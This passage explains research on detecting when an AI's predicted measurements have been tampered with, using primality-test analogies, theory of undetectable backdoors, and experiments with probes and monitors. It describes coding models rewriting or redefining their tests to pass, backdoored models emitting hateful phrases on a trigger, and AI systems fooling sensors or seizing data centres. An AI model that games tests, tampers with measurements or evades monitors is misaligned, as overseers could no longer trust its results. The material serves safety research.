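The Miller-Rabin test looks at some of the steps on the way to the Fermat test's result. For 561 and base 2, the relevant remainders are:

| Power of 2 | Remainder when divided by 561 |
|---|---|
| 2³⁵ | 263 |
| 2⁷⁰ | 166 |
| 2¹⁴⁰ | 67 |
| 2²⁸⁰ | 1 |
| 2⁵⁶⁰ | 1 |

Each row is the square of the row above. The step from 67 to 1 shows that 561 is not prime. The square of 67 is 4,489, which is 8 × 561 + 1. If 561 were prime, only 1 and 560 could have a square that leaves a remainder of 1, because a prime that divides (x − 1)(x + 1) must divide one of the two brackets. For x = 67 the brackets are 66 and 68. The first shares the factor 33 with 561 and the second shares 17, so this step also gives the factorization 561 = 33 × 17. Only 10 of the 560 possible bases fail to show in this way that 561 is not prime.

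Another good test, a randomised version of AKS, replaces the base a with a + X, where X is a placeholder. For a prime n, all the middle terms of (a + X)ⁿ are multiples of n and drop out, but for 561 some remain, such as the X³ term of (1 + X)⁵⁶¹, whose coefficient leaves a remainder of 187 when divided by 561. The full expansion would take far too long to compute, so the test sets Xʳ equal to 1 for some small r.

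### From numbers to diamonds

Christiano's analogy was with cameras that show smiling people, but it works the same way for the vault.

| Prime numbers | The vault |
|---|---|
| Random numbers often pass the Fermat test | Ordinary situations often lead to a forecast of a steady diamond |
| People explain this with the idea "n is prime" | People explain this with the idea "the diamond is safe" |
| Carmichael numbers also pass | Plans that tamper with the sensors also lead to this forecast |
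| A search for a passing number with an extra property finds a Carmichael number | A search for a plan that works against a skilled robber finds tampering |

As robbers become more skilled, fewer honest plans work, so a larger share of the plans with a good forecast involve tampering. The AI can find a tampering plan without any concept of tampering, by trying plans until the forecast shows a diamond, just as a program can try numbers until one passes a test.

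The danger is that the reasoning the predictor learned from ordinary footage also forecasts the tampered picture correctly, as the Fermat test's arithmetic does for 561. A search would have no tendency to select tampering that the predictor has never learned about and can't foresee, because such tampering would not improve the forecast.

The analogy is weak in one respect, because good primality tests can distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers. Christiano had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that nobody knows how to tell apart efficiently.

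The analogy is also weak because being prime has little internal structure, and Christiano described it as more like a raw fact about the world. A diamond has a position, a weight and a history, and a predictor that tracked these from moment to moment would go through different states if someone covered the lens with tape. For the analogy to hold, the predictor would have to predict the picture correctly in both cases without tracking either the diamond or the tape. Christiano found this "extremely weird", but ARC wanted to rule it out because it looks for methods that work in the worst case.

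### Other methods that would fail

If no efficient discriminator exists, the problem affects much more than the normal-reason test. Most of the 2021 proposals for training an honest reporter try to give honest answers a lower loss than dishonest ones, which doesn't help if training can't produce a reporter that recognises tampering. The Alignment Research Center pointed out that even perfect labels for arbitrarily complicated situations would not be enough. This is worse than the human simulator problem, where an honest reporter is possible but training may produce a human simulator instead.

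Interpretability research, which studies how networks work internally, has the same limit. It can help people who lack a training signal for a discriminator, but understanding the network better won't give them an efficient discriminator if none exists.

In debate, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and in amplification, AI assistants help a person answer questions they couldn't answer alone. The Alignment Research Center expected both methods to rely on searching for hypotheses about the world that people can understand with help. If opaque predictors make much better forecasts than any such hypothesis, developers must either use the predictors, which brings back the original problem, or use a weaker system. The weaker system might be safe, but using it could still end badly if rivals use the stronger one.

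Christiano thought it might be possible to overcome these problems in practice for a long time, perhaps even for fairly superhuman systems. He concluded only that a method meant to work indefinitely would have to use some further fact about tampering.

### Christiano's estimate of 20%

In the same post, Christiano guessed that there was perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is both true and strong enough to rule out undetected tampering. That was high enough for ARC to keep this as its main plan.

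The claim was doubted partly because it is so broad. A statement about all circuits would have consequences for number theory, dynamical systems and neural networks, and Christiano had never seen anything quite like it. The lack of counterexamples was only weak evidence for the claim because "distinct mechanisms" had no precise definition. Few people could look for a counterexample without first spending a long time on vague philosophy, and supporters might define the categories to exclude any that were found.

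On the other side, it seems odd for a hidden structure to affect a circuit's output without being detectable. Christiano thought this intuition weaker than it looks, because some calculations reveal that a structure exists without making it explicit. Suppose a manager has as many workers as jobs and a table of who can do which job. The manager replaces each "yes" with a random number and each "no" with zero, then computes the determinant, a single number that summarises a square table. The determinant is almost certain to be nonzero if every worker can be given a different suitable job, and it is always zero otherwise, so it shows whether an assignment exists without producing one.

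Christiano's more recent forecast, in *Returning to ARC*, gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious aims before AI makes its work obsolete. Those aims are finding explanations automatically, handling real-world data and estimating how models behave, and they do not include telling mechanisms apart.

### A discriminator that exists but cannot be found

Christiano's other reason for doubt was that a discriminator may exist without anyone having a way to find it. For example, mathematicians long had the Fermat test but no efficient test that reliably excluded Carmichael numbers. An automatic method for getting from the first test to the second, without using any facts about numbers, would have had to discover something that people did not know until the 1970s.

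The owner of the vault needs a method that turns her predictor into a discriminator, ideally with no more effort than it took to train the predictor. Christiano suggested looking for a short description of the stronger test in terms of the weaker one, such as a list of parts of the Fermat test to randomise. If this list had fewer parameters than the Fermat test, a simple search should find it at least as quickly as it finds the test. Christiano thought such a description was plausible, particularly for AKS, but noted that one of the two problems might still be much easier for gradient descent, the usual method of training networks.

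In the Miller-Rabin example, whether the suspicious step from 67 to 1 appears in the Fermat test's working depends on how 2⁵⁶¹ is computed. One standard method goes through 2³⁵, 2⁷⁰, 2¹⁴⁰ and 2²⁸⁰, so the step is already there. Someone who recorded this working for thousands of primes might notice that whenever squaring gives 1, the number before it is 1 or n − 1. That regularity would be enough to flag 561. Another standard method squares 2 repeatedly to get 2², 2⁴, 2⁸ and so on, then multiplies some of the results together. It gives the same final remainder, but 67 never appears. Similarly, two predictors could make identical forecasts even though only one's working contains evidence of tampering.

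The Game of Life is a more hopeful case. Its rules fit into perhaps 200 bits, while the explanation of a correlation might involve a pattern of 250 cells, so an explanation can be larger than the thing it explains, but it may still be easy to find. The Alignment Research Center observed that gliders produce a large correlation only because they often form by chance, so a search that uses about as much compute as running the model should find them. In the Fermat test, a search has nothing comparable to find when the factors of 561 never appear in the working.

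### What the theory of backdoors has settled

In one of the clearest formal results, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues showed in 2022 how to plant a backdoor that no efficient defender can detect, even with a full view of the model. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* points out that this result covers a defender who has to judge the model without being given a particular input. The normal-reason test has an easier task because it judges one forecast at a time. Goldwasser and colleagues also found a defence for that setting. It averages the model's answers over small random changes to the input and works if the model is smooth enough.

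*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, the 2024 paper behind the decision-tree defence, studies this easier task as a game between an attacker and a defender. A defender with unlimited computing power can train a new function on a modest number of the suspect function's outputs and use it to predict the output for the given input. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the input if the vote differs from the suspect function's output.

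Suppose the attacker may alter one input in a million and the class of functions has a VC dimension of 1,000. Each time the defender trains on about 200,000 samples, the chance that any of them is altered is below a fifth. According to the proof, the defender has about a 98.5% chance of winning. The general version of this strategy takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues proved that an efficient version exists whenever an efficient algorithm can learn the functions from examples.

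They also proved that, under two standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence works for all circuits of reasonable size. The attacker starts with a function whose outputs look random to anyone without a secret key, then obfuscates it, rewriting it so that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its outputs. After learning the trigger, the attacker makes a "punctured" key that can compute every output except the one at the trigger. The attacker then sets that output to the opposite value and obfuscates the result.

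The proof uses an intermediate version in which the attacker writes in the *correct* answer at the trigger. This version behaves exactly like the original, so obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. It is also indistinguishable from the backdoored version, because the correct answer at the trigger looks like a coin flip to someone who has only the punctured key. An efficient defender can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing.

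The assumption behind the normal-reason test fails here because the defender can't find a discriminator for the backdoored function, although one certainly exists. A very short program can check whether the input is the trigger, and a defender who had the original key could also detect the trigger easily. But the defender can't work out the program or the key from the finished circuit.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, but finds it much more plausible that training obfuscates a network in a looser sense. It proposes watching the training, which might play the role of the secret key. Each time the model learned a fact, the overseer's explanation would be updated to include it, so a plan that relied on that fact could not surprise the overseer later. In its 2026 account of its research, ARC says it believes that watching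 the training is necessary for detectors that keep working against an adversary.

Watching training should help against obfuscation, where someone or something had the structure and hid it. It may help less in cases like the Fermat test. If a network learned only to compute powers and compare remainders, a complete record of its training would show how it learned this but might contain nothing about factors.

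Defence by retraining is one of the positive results, but it depends on the trigger being random, whereas a scheming model would choose when to act by reasoning about its situation. Fresh models trained on its answers might also develop the same scheme. Defences like the one for decision trees may work better here because they involve no retraining. Christiano and colleagues left open whether an efficient defence exists for shallow circuits, which compute each answer in only a few layers of steps.

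Other papers report similarly mixed results. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) fixes the distribution of inputs instead of letting the attacker choose it. It finds a defence for every task with bounded VC dimension, and a cryptographic attack that rules out a defence for another task. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), by Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, examines whether a defender can clean a model without detecting anything. This works for some well-behaved classes of functions, but for arbitrary distributions, querying the suspect model is at most a constant factor faster than learning from random samples. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) studies backdoors that are hidden statistically, not just computationally, from a defender who can read the weights. It also notes that earlier constructions based on obfuscation remain far from practical.

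The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also stated a related assumption as a formal conjecture in *A computational no-coincidence principle* (February 2025). It concerns reversible circuits that turn 3n bits into 3n bits, and the property that no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. There are 2²ⁿ such inputs, and if a circuit behaved randomly, each would have a 1 in 2ⁿ chance of producing such an output. The chance that none of them does is about e to the power −2ⁿ, which is already less than 1 in 10⁴⁴⁰ for n = 10. The conjecture is that there is an efficient checker that accepts some reasonably short explanation for every circuit with this property, but accepts no explanation for 99% of random circuits.

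*Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (Dunbar and Aaronson, 2025) proposes certain wide random neural networks as another setting for the conjecture. It proves that such networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function is nonlinear and averages zero on normally distributed inputs, which is true of tanh but not of ReLU.

If the conjecture is true, it supports ARC's belief that surprising behaviour has an explanation. But it doesn't imply that anyone can find the explanation efficiently, or use it to tell which of two mechanisms was at work in a single case.

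### Tampering without knowledge

It would be strange to call a predictor dishonest if it handled tampering the way the Fermat test handles 561. Christiano wrote that such a predictor in some sense "doesn't know" whether the sensor readings are accurate, and could not answer the question honestly even if it wanted to. There would be no latent knowledge to elicit, so this case arguably falls outside the original problem.

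ARC's informal conditions for knowledge support the same conclusion. One of them requires an internal feature that is correlated with the fact and improves the model's predictions because of that correlation. When the Fermat test's working includes the step from 67 to 1, that step shows that 561 is composite, but the test's result depends only on the final remainder. By this condition the test does not know that 561 is composite, although a person who read the working could find out. A model can therefore contain information that is useful to an overseer without knowing that information itself.

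Christiano did not want to dismiss the case on these grounds. With a clear definition of knowledge, it might be fair to treat such a disaster as an ordinary mistake, like an AI starting a nuclear war that an equally competent person might also have started. But while the definition is vague, people could use it to class every failure they don't understand as something the AI did not know, and the owner would lose her diamond however the failure was classed.

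It is harder to believe that an AI could *plan* elaborate tampering without any trace of it. Blind search can cover all the combinations of 30 optional actions. With 300, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe, so something has to guide the search towards plans that work. Whatever guides it might contain the trace of tampering that the predictor lacks.

### Three fallbacks

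The Alignment Research Center described three approaches that might work even if the predictor's mechanisms are indistinguishable. The most direct is to harden the sensors until tampering is more difficult than protecting the diamond. People could install many redundant sensors, pay experts to attack them and use AI systems to look for weaknesses. They could reject any record of actions and readings that *might* involve tampering, so they would not need a sensor that always detects a robot rebellion. They could also watch for attempts to hand the job over to other agents, which many of the most frightening plans involve.

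This depends heavily on what the predictor takes a sensor reading to be. If a reading is whatever ends up in a dataset in some data centre, then an AI that seizes the data centre can rewrite it, and no amount of work on the cameras will prevent that. Christiano also found it frightening to rely on a world where the most capable systems would tamper if they could and only the balance of physical power stops them.

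A second approach requires less of the sensors, which need only be good enough that nobody can fool them by accident. If a random plan has one chance in a trillion of fooling them all, an AI that tries a billion random plans has about a 0.1% chance of finding one that works. An AI that regularly finds such plans must therefore have a proposer, a part that suggests promising plans. The hope is that the proposer distinguishes tampering from honest work even if the predictor doesn't.

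Carmichael numbers illustrate the hope. A random number that passes the Fermat test is nearly always prime, but Carmichael numbers pass it and are composite. One way to produce them is to find a k for which 6k + 1, 12k + 1 and 18k + 1 are all prime. Their product is then a Carmichael number. For k = 1 this gives 7 × 13 × 19, or 1,729. A program that uses this method has the factors in its working, so an overseer who inspects the working can see that the program is producing composites, even though they pass the Fermat test.

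But other proposers may not work like this recipe. Christiano thought that if a predictor can forecast success without distinguishing the mechanisms, a proposer might be able to suggest successful plans without distinguishing them either. Any proposer that favours competent plans will also suggest successful tampering more often than chance. And the simple plan of building another agent and having it tamper is always available. Christiano answered that this agent would have to tamper deliberately, so one might detect the tampering in its computation instead.

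The remaining approach is to check that the AI understands its situation well enough for the strange case not to arise. Researchers would define knowledge formally, design a method that catches all the tampering an AI knows about, and verify that the AI would know if tampering occurred. They might show that a model with a detailed mechanical understanding of cameras can't handle tampering the way the Fermat test handles 561, and monitor whether real models have this understanding. Or they might track how hard it is to train a model to answer questions about what is happening in the world, and treat a sudden increase in difficulty as a warning.

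Christiano called this a vague catch-all, and it needs the definition of knowledge that ARC has so far done without. The check could also succeed on everything people think to ask about but miss the one thing that matters. For example, a model might simulate every ray of light from the diamond to the lens but use an opaque shortcut for what happens to the recording afterwards. A robber who altered the recording would then leave no recognisable trace in the model's computation.

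## Experiments on detecting tampered measurements

Theory has not settled whether tampering usually leaves a recognisable trace in a real network, but researchers can at least look for one in experiments. An experiment on the normal-reason test needs an observable result that at least two mechanisms can produce, a trusted set in which only one of them occurs, and ground truth that the researchers use only for scoring. The test cases should also include untampered outcomes that differ from the trusted ones, because otherwise a detector could score well by flagging everything unfamiliar.

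Most of the detectors below are classifiers, or measures of how far a network's activations (its internal values on an input) lie from those on trusted data. If a detector scores well, real and tampered cases differ in some way, but the score doesn't show how the detector distinguished them. An explanation of the trusted cases might still have missed the difference.

### Toy worlds

In 2022, Christiano proposed three small worlds for experiments on detecting tampered measurements. One is a grid with walls, movable rocks of various weights and colours, and a diamond on a pressure plate. The plate measures the weight on it, and two cameras record the colour of what is in front of them. A robot moves around for 200 timesteps, and then a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the edge of the grid. A model learns to predict the sensor readings from the starting position and the robot's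 actions. An honest plan traps the robber, while a tampering plan puts diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and later gets something as heavy as the diamond onto the plate.

In the second world, a model turns 10,000 bits into an image by treating them as instructions to draw lines, circles, squares and single pixels. A second model detects a square near the centre. It usually detects one because an instruction drew a square there, but sometimes because four separate lines happen to form one. The task is to use both models' activations to tell the two cases apart. The third world is a version of the Game of Life example in which an agent can send in gliders from the edge.

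Christiano expected ordinary training to solve all three, because a human simulator has little advantage over a direct translator in worlds this simple. So a classifier that protected the diamond in the gridworld would provide almost no evidence for the normal-reason test. A solution that worked by explaining the trusted cases would be harder to build but much more informative.

The same post suggests less artificial cases in language models. A character in a story may answer a factual question wrongly because the model can't answer it, or because the model predicts that the character couldn't. A character may scream from fear or from excitement. Nobody plants these mechanisms, so scoring is difficult because someone has to establish which one produced a given output.

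### Redwood Research's measurement tampering benchmark

The studies described here use settings other than the gridworld, though one is similar to it. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, which Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research published in 2023, includes a vault written in Python as a list that contains a diamond object. A protector and a robber each run a few lines of code, and the program then prints three measurements: the greatest shine in the vault, the greatest hardness, and a description that should include the word "Diamond". In one tampered example, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond and rewrites the functions that report the shine and the description. When the robber takes the diamond, all three measurements still look right.

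The benchmark has four datasets. Each has a trusted part without tampering and a wider, harder part where tampering sometimes occurs.

| Dataset | What the owner wants to know | Measurements | Trusted part | Successful tampering in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | Is the diamond still in the list? | Shine, hardness, printed description | Programs built from 29 simple action templates | 10% of untrusted cases |
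| Generated stories | Does the AI in the story really reach its profit target? | What an auditor would learn from the bank's website, a call to the bank and the transactions | Simply written stories from a narrower range of prompts | 13% of all cases |
| Text properties | Does a text meet a certain condition? | Whether a rewritten version has positive emotions, predictions and a film reference | Cases without the edits that imitate these properties | 2% of all cases |
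| Function correctness | Is a program correct? | Results of 5 to 10 tests | Functions of at most four lines | 5% of untrusted cases |

Roger and colleagues trained a language model to predict the measurements on both parts, so its training data contained tampering but no labels that identified it. They then tried to turn this predictor into a tampering detector. They scored detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random real success above a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. For the diamond dataset, they did not score cases where the diamond was still there but at least one measurement would have looked right without it. These cases, which resemble a stored picture playing in front of a real diamond, made up half of the generated data.

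Several of the detectors were probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations. For "dirtiness probing", the researchers trained a probe to separate trusted successes from untrusted ones. They hoped that fake successes would look even less like the trusted ones than real successes did. Another method removed the direction in the activations that tracks whether all measurements look right, then trained a probe on the trusted data. The most successful method overall, probing for evidence of tampering, used cases where the measurements contradicted each other, which meant that something like tampering must have happened. The researchers trained a probe to separate these cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where all the measurements looked right.

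In the paper's example of setting thresholds on the diamond dataset, the evidence probe has an AUROC of 0.93 and dirtiness probing has 0.91. Anyone using these detectors must also choose the score at which to flag a case as fake. Roger and colleagues chose it by modelling the scores as a mixture of two normal curves, which requires no labels, and aiming to miss 5% of the fakes. The actual miss rates were 3.8% and 3.5%. They did not report how many real successes would be flagged. If real and fake scores followed normal curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.93 that missed 5% of fakes would also flag about a third of the real successes.

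The evidence probe did well on the vault even when the programs included types of action absent from its training. It wasn't simply rejecting whatever was new, which matters for honest but unusual outcomes. But its success depended on failed tampering leaving contradictory measurements behind. The text and function datasets lack such strong evidence, since a program can fail one test and pass another because of an innocent mistake. On the text dataset, the probe beat the simple baselines but fell well short of a probe trained on the true labels. On function correctness, no method beat the simplest baselines, and the model was also poor at predicting the measurements.

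### Exclusion fine-tuning and the normal reason

The benchmark's appendix describes a more direct use of the normal-reason idea. In it, an imaginary robot called Rob understands only how the predictor works on trusted data. Rob follows the computation behind the forecast for one measurement and tries to deduce the others. In an honest case, Rob recognises the step that normally determines whether there is a diamond, so Rob expects the other measurements to look right. In a tampered case, the first forecast arises in a way Rob has never seen, so Rob has no reason to expect anything about the rest.

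Nobody had an algorithm that could do Rob's job, so Roger and colleagues used exclusion fine-tuning as a simple substitute. Suppose the predictor has a signal D for the diamond and a separate tampering signal for each measurement. It forecasts that a measurement will look right if either D or that measurement's tampering signal is on. It also has an extra output for whether *all* the measurements will look right. The method has three steps:

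- Keep training the forecasts of individual measurements on all the data.
- Train the extra output on the same data, except for untrusted cases in which every measurement looks right. These are the cases that mix real successes with fakes.
- Use the extra output as the detector.

The extra output can be correct on the remaining data by following D alone. The hope is that training will therefore connect it to D rather than to the tampering signals, so that it stays low when the diamond is gone. The method relies on training, not a written explanation, to keep the part of the computation that accounts for trusted successes and drop the part that accounts for tampering.

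Training could also produce an extra output that checks whether every individual forecast is positive, which would fit the remaining data equally well. This output would accept all successful tampering, and Roger and colleagues give it as a case where the method fails.

Exclusion fine-tuning scored 0.89 on the diamond dataset, but a simpler version that trained only the extra output, without the individual forecasts, scored 0.90. The individual forecasts were supposed to keep the tampering signals separate, so that separation probably does not explain the method's result, as the paper acknowledges. Exclusion fine-tuning performed poorly on the stories and did not do well on the other two datasets either.

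These small predictors may also have lacked a suitable signal D. When the researchers replaced Python's keywords and other common words with arbitrary letters, the scores barely changed. They took this as a hint that the models relied mostly on patterns in the dataset rather than on prior knowledge of Python. The models could still have been tracking the diamond in the unfamiliar notation, or they could have learned which combinations of symbols usually go with which readings.

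Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, also used the diamond and story datasets. Their method trains two classifiers to agree on trusted data and to disagree confidently on the untrusted cases where they already disagree most. Ideally, one learns to detect whether the diamond is there and the other whether the measurements look right. The method needs an estimate of how often those two answers differ, but it doesn't use measurements from the untrusted data. On the diamond dataset it came within 0.01 of the evidence probe, which was still the best method on both datasets.

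In experiments by Daniels and colleagues, the evidence probe scored 0.985 on diamonds and 0.961 on stories, compared with the 0.95 and 0.86 they quote from the original paper. They suspect that random differences between the underlying predictors caused the higher scores, and they caution against direct comparison. Because their own method works without contradictory measurements, it might still help against an AI that never leaves traces of a failed attempt. However, the classifiers can disagree about an irrelevant feature, so someone may need a few true labels to choose the right one.

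### Models that follow Alice or Bob

EleutherAI's study *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, by David Johnston, Arkajyoti Chakraborty and Nora Belrose, is closer to the normal-reason test in that most of its detectors are trained only on normal cases. The researchers fine-tuned two language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on questions about topics such as arithmetic, cities and the mood of a text. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained Bob.

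In the original version of this task, a detector could succeed just by recognising the name. The researchers therefore used sixteen names that went with Alice's behaviour and sixteen that went with Bob's. The detector's trusted data contained only Alice-like cases, drawn from the easiest quarter of the questions and using four of the Alice-like names. The test used the hardest quarter of the questions and the other twelve names of each kind. Even honest answers in the test therefore differed from the trusted data, and the detector still had to accept them.

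Most of the detectors measured statistical distance. A common choice was the Mahalanobis distance, which is how far a new activation lies from the average trusted activation, adjusted for how much the trusted activations vary in each direction. Other detectors used attribution, which estimates how much the model's yes-or-no answer would change if part of its computation were replaced. The table gives the average AUROC over all detectors for some of the tasks, with the best detector's score in brackets.

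| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| Populations of cities | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 (0.96) | 0.53 (0.56) |
| Mood of a text | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |
| Science questions | 0.52 (0.64) | 0.42 (0.57) |

Detection was easy in arithmetic and close to guessing in several other tasks, and no detector worked across all models and tasks. Problems with the model or the data explain some of the failures. Llama never properly learned to treat the two sets of names differently on the science questions, so there was little to detect. In that dataset, the correct answer was "true" in over 99% of the easy cases and "false" in over 99% of the hard ones. Llama did learn to switch behaviour on the mood and population tasks, but the detectors still did badly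 there.

The most relevant cases are those in which Alice and Bob would give the same answer, since a tampered picture of a diamond likewise matches an honest one. The best detector for Mistral, which also had access to the unlabelled test data, scored 0.93 on these cases and 0.96 where the answers differed. It may have detected that the model reached the same answer in two different ways, or that the prompt contained a Bob-like name, regardless of how the model used it. Adding more names made detection harder in nearly every task, which suggests that recognising names accounted for part of the earlier scores.

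Attribution comes closer to explaining why the model gave its answer, but it did not improve the average scores. With one standard way of scoring outliers, attribution scored 0.85 on Mistral, the same as plain activations, and 0.73 on Llama, where plain activations scored 0.76. Attribution was modestly better than guessing in several settings where distances between activations detected nothing, and the reverse was much less common. The two approaches therefore seem to detect partly different things, although Johnston and colleagues got no improvement from simply combining them.

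### Trusted examples as an explanation

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, use a newer method that tests how well a model's behaviour on trusted samples accounts for its output on a new input, without measuring distances between activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights, keeping them close to their trained values. After each change, they record the loss on every trusted sample and on the new input, treating the model's original answer as correct. If the losses rise and fall together, the outputs probably depend on the same parts of the network. The method flags the new input if its loss varies independently.

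The idea works for backdoors because a hidden trigger must not disturb normal behaviour, so a backdoor tends to rely on combinations of weights that can change without affecting ordinary answers. In one experiment, the researchers trained a small language model to respond with a hateful phrase whenever the text described the user as a software engineer. Their method scored 0.982, while the best detector based on activations scored 0.761. On a model deliberately trained to make triggered and normal activations hard to separate, their method scored 1.000 and the best alternative scored 0.910.

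Keenan and colleagues report that this method's performance declines gradually when up to 5% of the trusted samples carry the same trigger. This may be partly because the default score averages over all trusted samples, which limits the effect of a few tampered ones. The averaging serves a purpose similar to that of the tolerance ε, but this method has no list of mechanisms from which to leave one out.

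The experiments also don't show that the method would accept a new defence. In the backdoor experiments, the honest inputs resembled the trusted ones. When the researchers gave an image classifier pictures from a different dataset, these formed separate clusters, and the paper describes the ability to detect such inputs as an advantage. But it could cause false alarms for an owner who wants to accept unfamiliar, honest outcomes.

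### Tampered tests in coding models

Coding models sometimes tamper with their tests without anyone planting the behaviour, which makes them a more realistic subject than backdoors. Jiang, Li and colleagues (*HACKTRACE*, 2026) collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B to solve programming problems. In one setting, the model could edit the visible tests as well as its own program. Another AI model used the final files and the results of hidden tests to judge whether each attempt involved tampering, hard-coded answers or similar shortcuts. The researchers then trained a detector on these labels to recognise shortcuts from Qwen3-8B's activations as it writes code.

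Together with simple features of the finished files, the activations gave an average AUROC of 0.997 on problems the detector had not seen. When detectors learned only from successful exploits, their AUROC for detecting attempted shortcuts on problems with editable tests was between 0.133 and 0.650, often worse than guessing, because failed attempts had been labeled as innocent. Training on labels for attempts raised the AUROC to between 0.962 and 0.998.

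These scores are excellent, but the detector was solving a different problem from the one the normal-reason test is for. It learned from 26,329 labelled shortcuts, whereas the normal-reason test is for tampering that nobody can label. The evidence was also easy to find. Where the model could edit its tests, 98.2% of the shortcuts changed the test file, which an overseer could discover by comparing two versions of it.

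*Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) uses less specific labels. The study fine-tunes three models on mixtures in which 5% to 90% of the examples show reward hacking. Its detector is trained only on activations from two other versions, one fine-tuned on no such examples and one fine-tuned only on them, and is then tested on the versions in between. This is a useful test of whether a detector works on new models, but the labels record which version wrote an answer, so the detector may learn differences unrelated to hacking.

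*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes experiments in which tampering emerged during reinforcement learning. While being trained on programming problems, the model Qwen3-4B learned to redefine the function that ran its tests, though no prompt or earlier training had encouraged this. The researchers trained their probe on examples from outside this environment, which is closer to an owner's position than having thousands of labelled cases.

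The two coding studies had different results when training penalised the model for whatever a detector flagged. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, strong penalties cut the share of passing solutions that cheated from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the detector stayed accurate. Wong and colleagues found that most runs still ended in reward hacking, and that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it would work during training.

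### How far this supports the explanation-based test

The studies differ in what their detectors use and where the tampering came from.

| Study | What the detector uses | Source of the tampering | Tampering in the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roger and colleagues, evidence probe | Contradictory measurements | Planted by the researchers | Yes, unlabelled |
| Roger and colleagues, exclusion fine-tuning | An assumed structure in the predictor, but no explicit explanation | Planted | Yes, unlabelled |
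| Daniels and colleagues | Disagreement between two classifiers | Planted, same datasets | Yes, unlabelled |
| Johnston and colleagues | Mostly statistical distance, sometimes attribution | Planted, as faulty answers | In the model's data, but not in the trusted set |
| Keenan and colleagues | Shared dependence on the weights | Planted, as backdoors | In the model's data, and up to 5% of the trusted set in one experiment |
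| Jiang and colleagues | Labelled shortcuts | The model's own | In the detector's data, with labels |
| *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* | Activations of a clean and a hacking version | Planted, by fine-tuning | Yes, in varying amounts |
| Wong and colleagues, probe | Examples from outside the environment | The model's own | Arose during training |

None of these detectors finds an explanation of the trusted cases and checks whether it also covers a new case. The results therefore support a premise of the normal-reason test, that different mechanisms often leave different traces inside a model, more than the test itself. That support is fairly good for backdoors, arithmetic and edited test files, but these are easy cases because the researchers either planted a sharp distinction or could see the tampering in the output.

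Exclusion fine-tuning is the closest thing to a test of the normal-reason idea. Its results are slight evidence against the idea, because the method worked about as well without the step that was supposed to make it work. The failures of the other detectors are weak evidence either way. A detector that measures the distance between activations may miss Bob's behaviour because the difficulty of the questions changed the activations more than the switch from Alice to Bob did. An explanation might ignore the effect of difficulty, but it might also miss the switch.

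Christiano's gridworld would allow a more direct comparison. Researchers could give an ordinary probe and an explanation-based detector the same trusted cases, then test both on cases where the diamond was stolen and on ways of trapping the robber that were absent from the trusted cases. If the explanation-based detector accepted the new traps and the probe did not, the explanation would have helped. Researchers would first need an explanation of the trained network to run this test.
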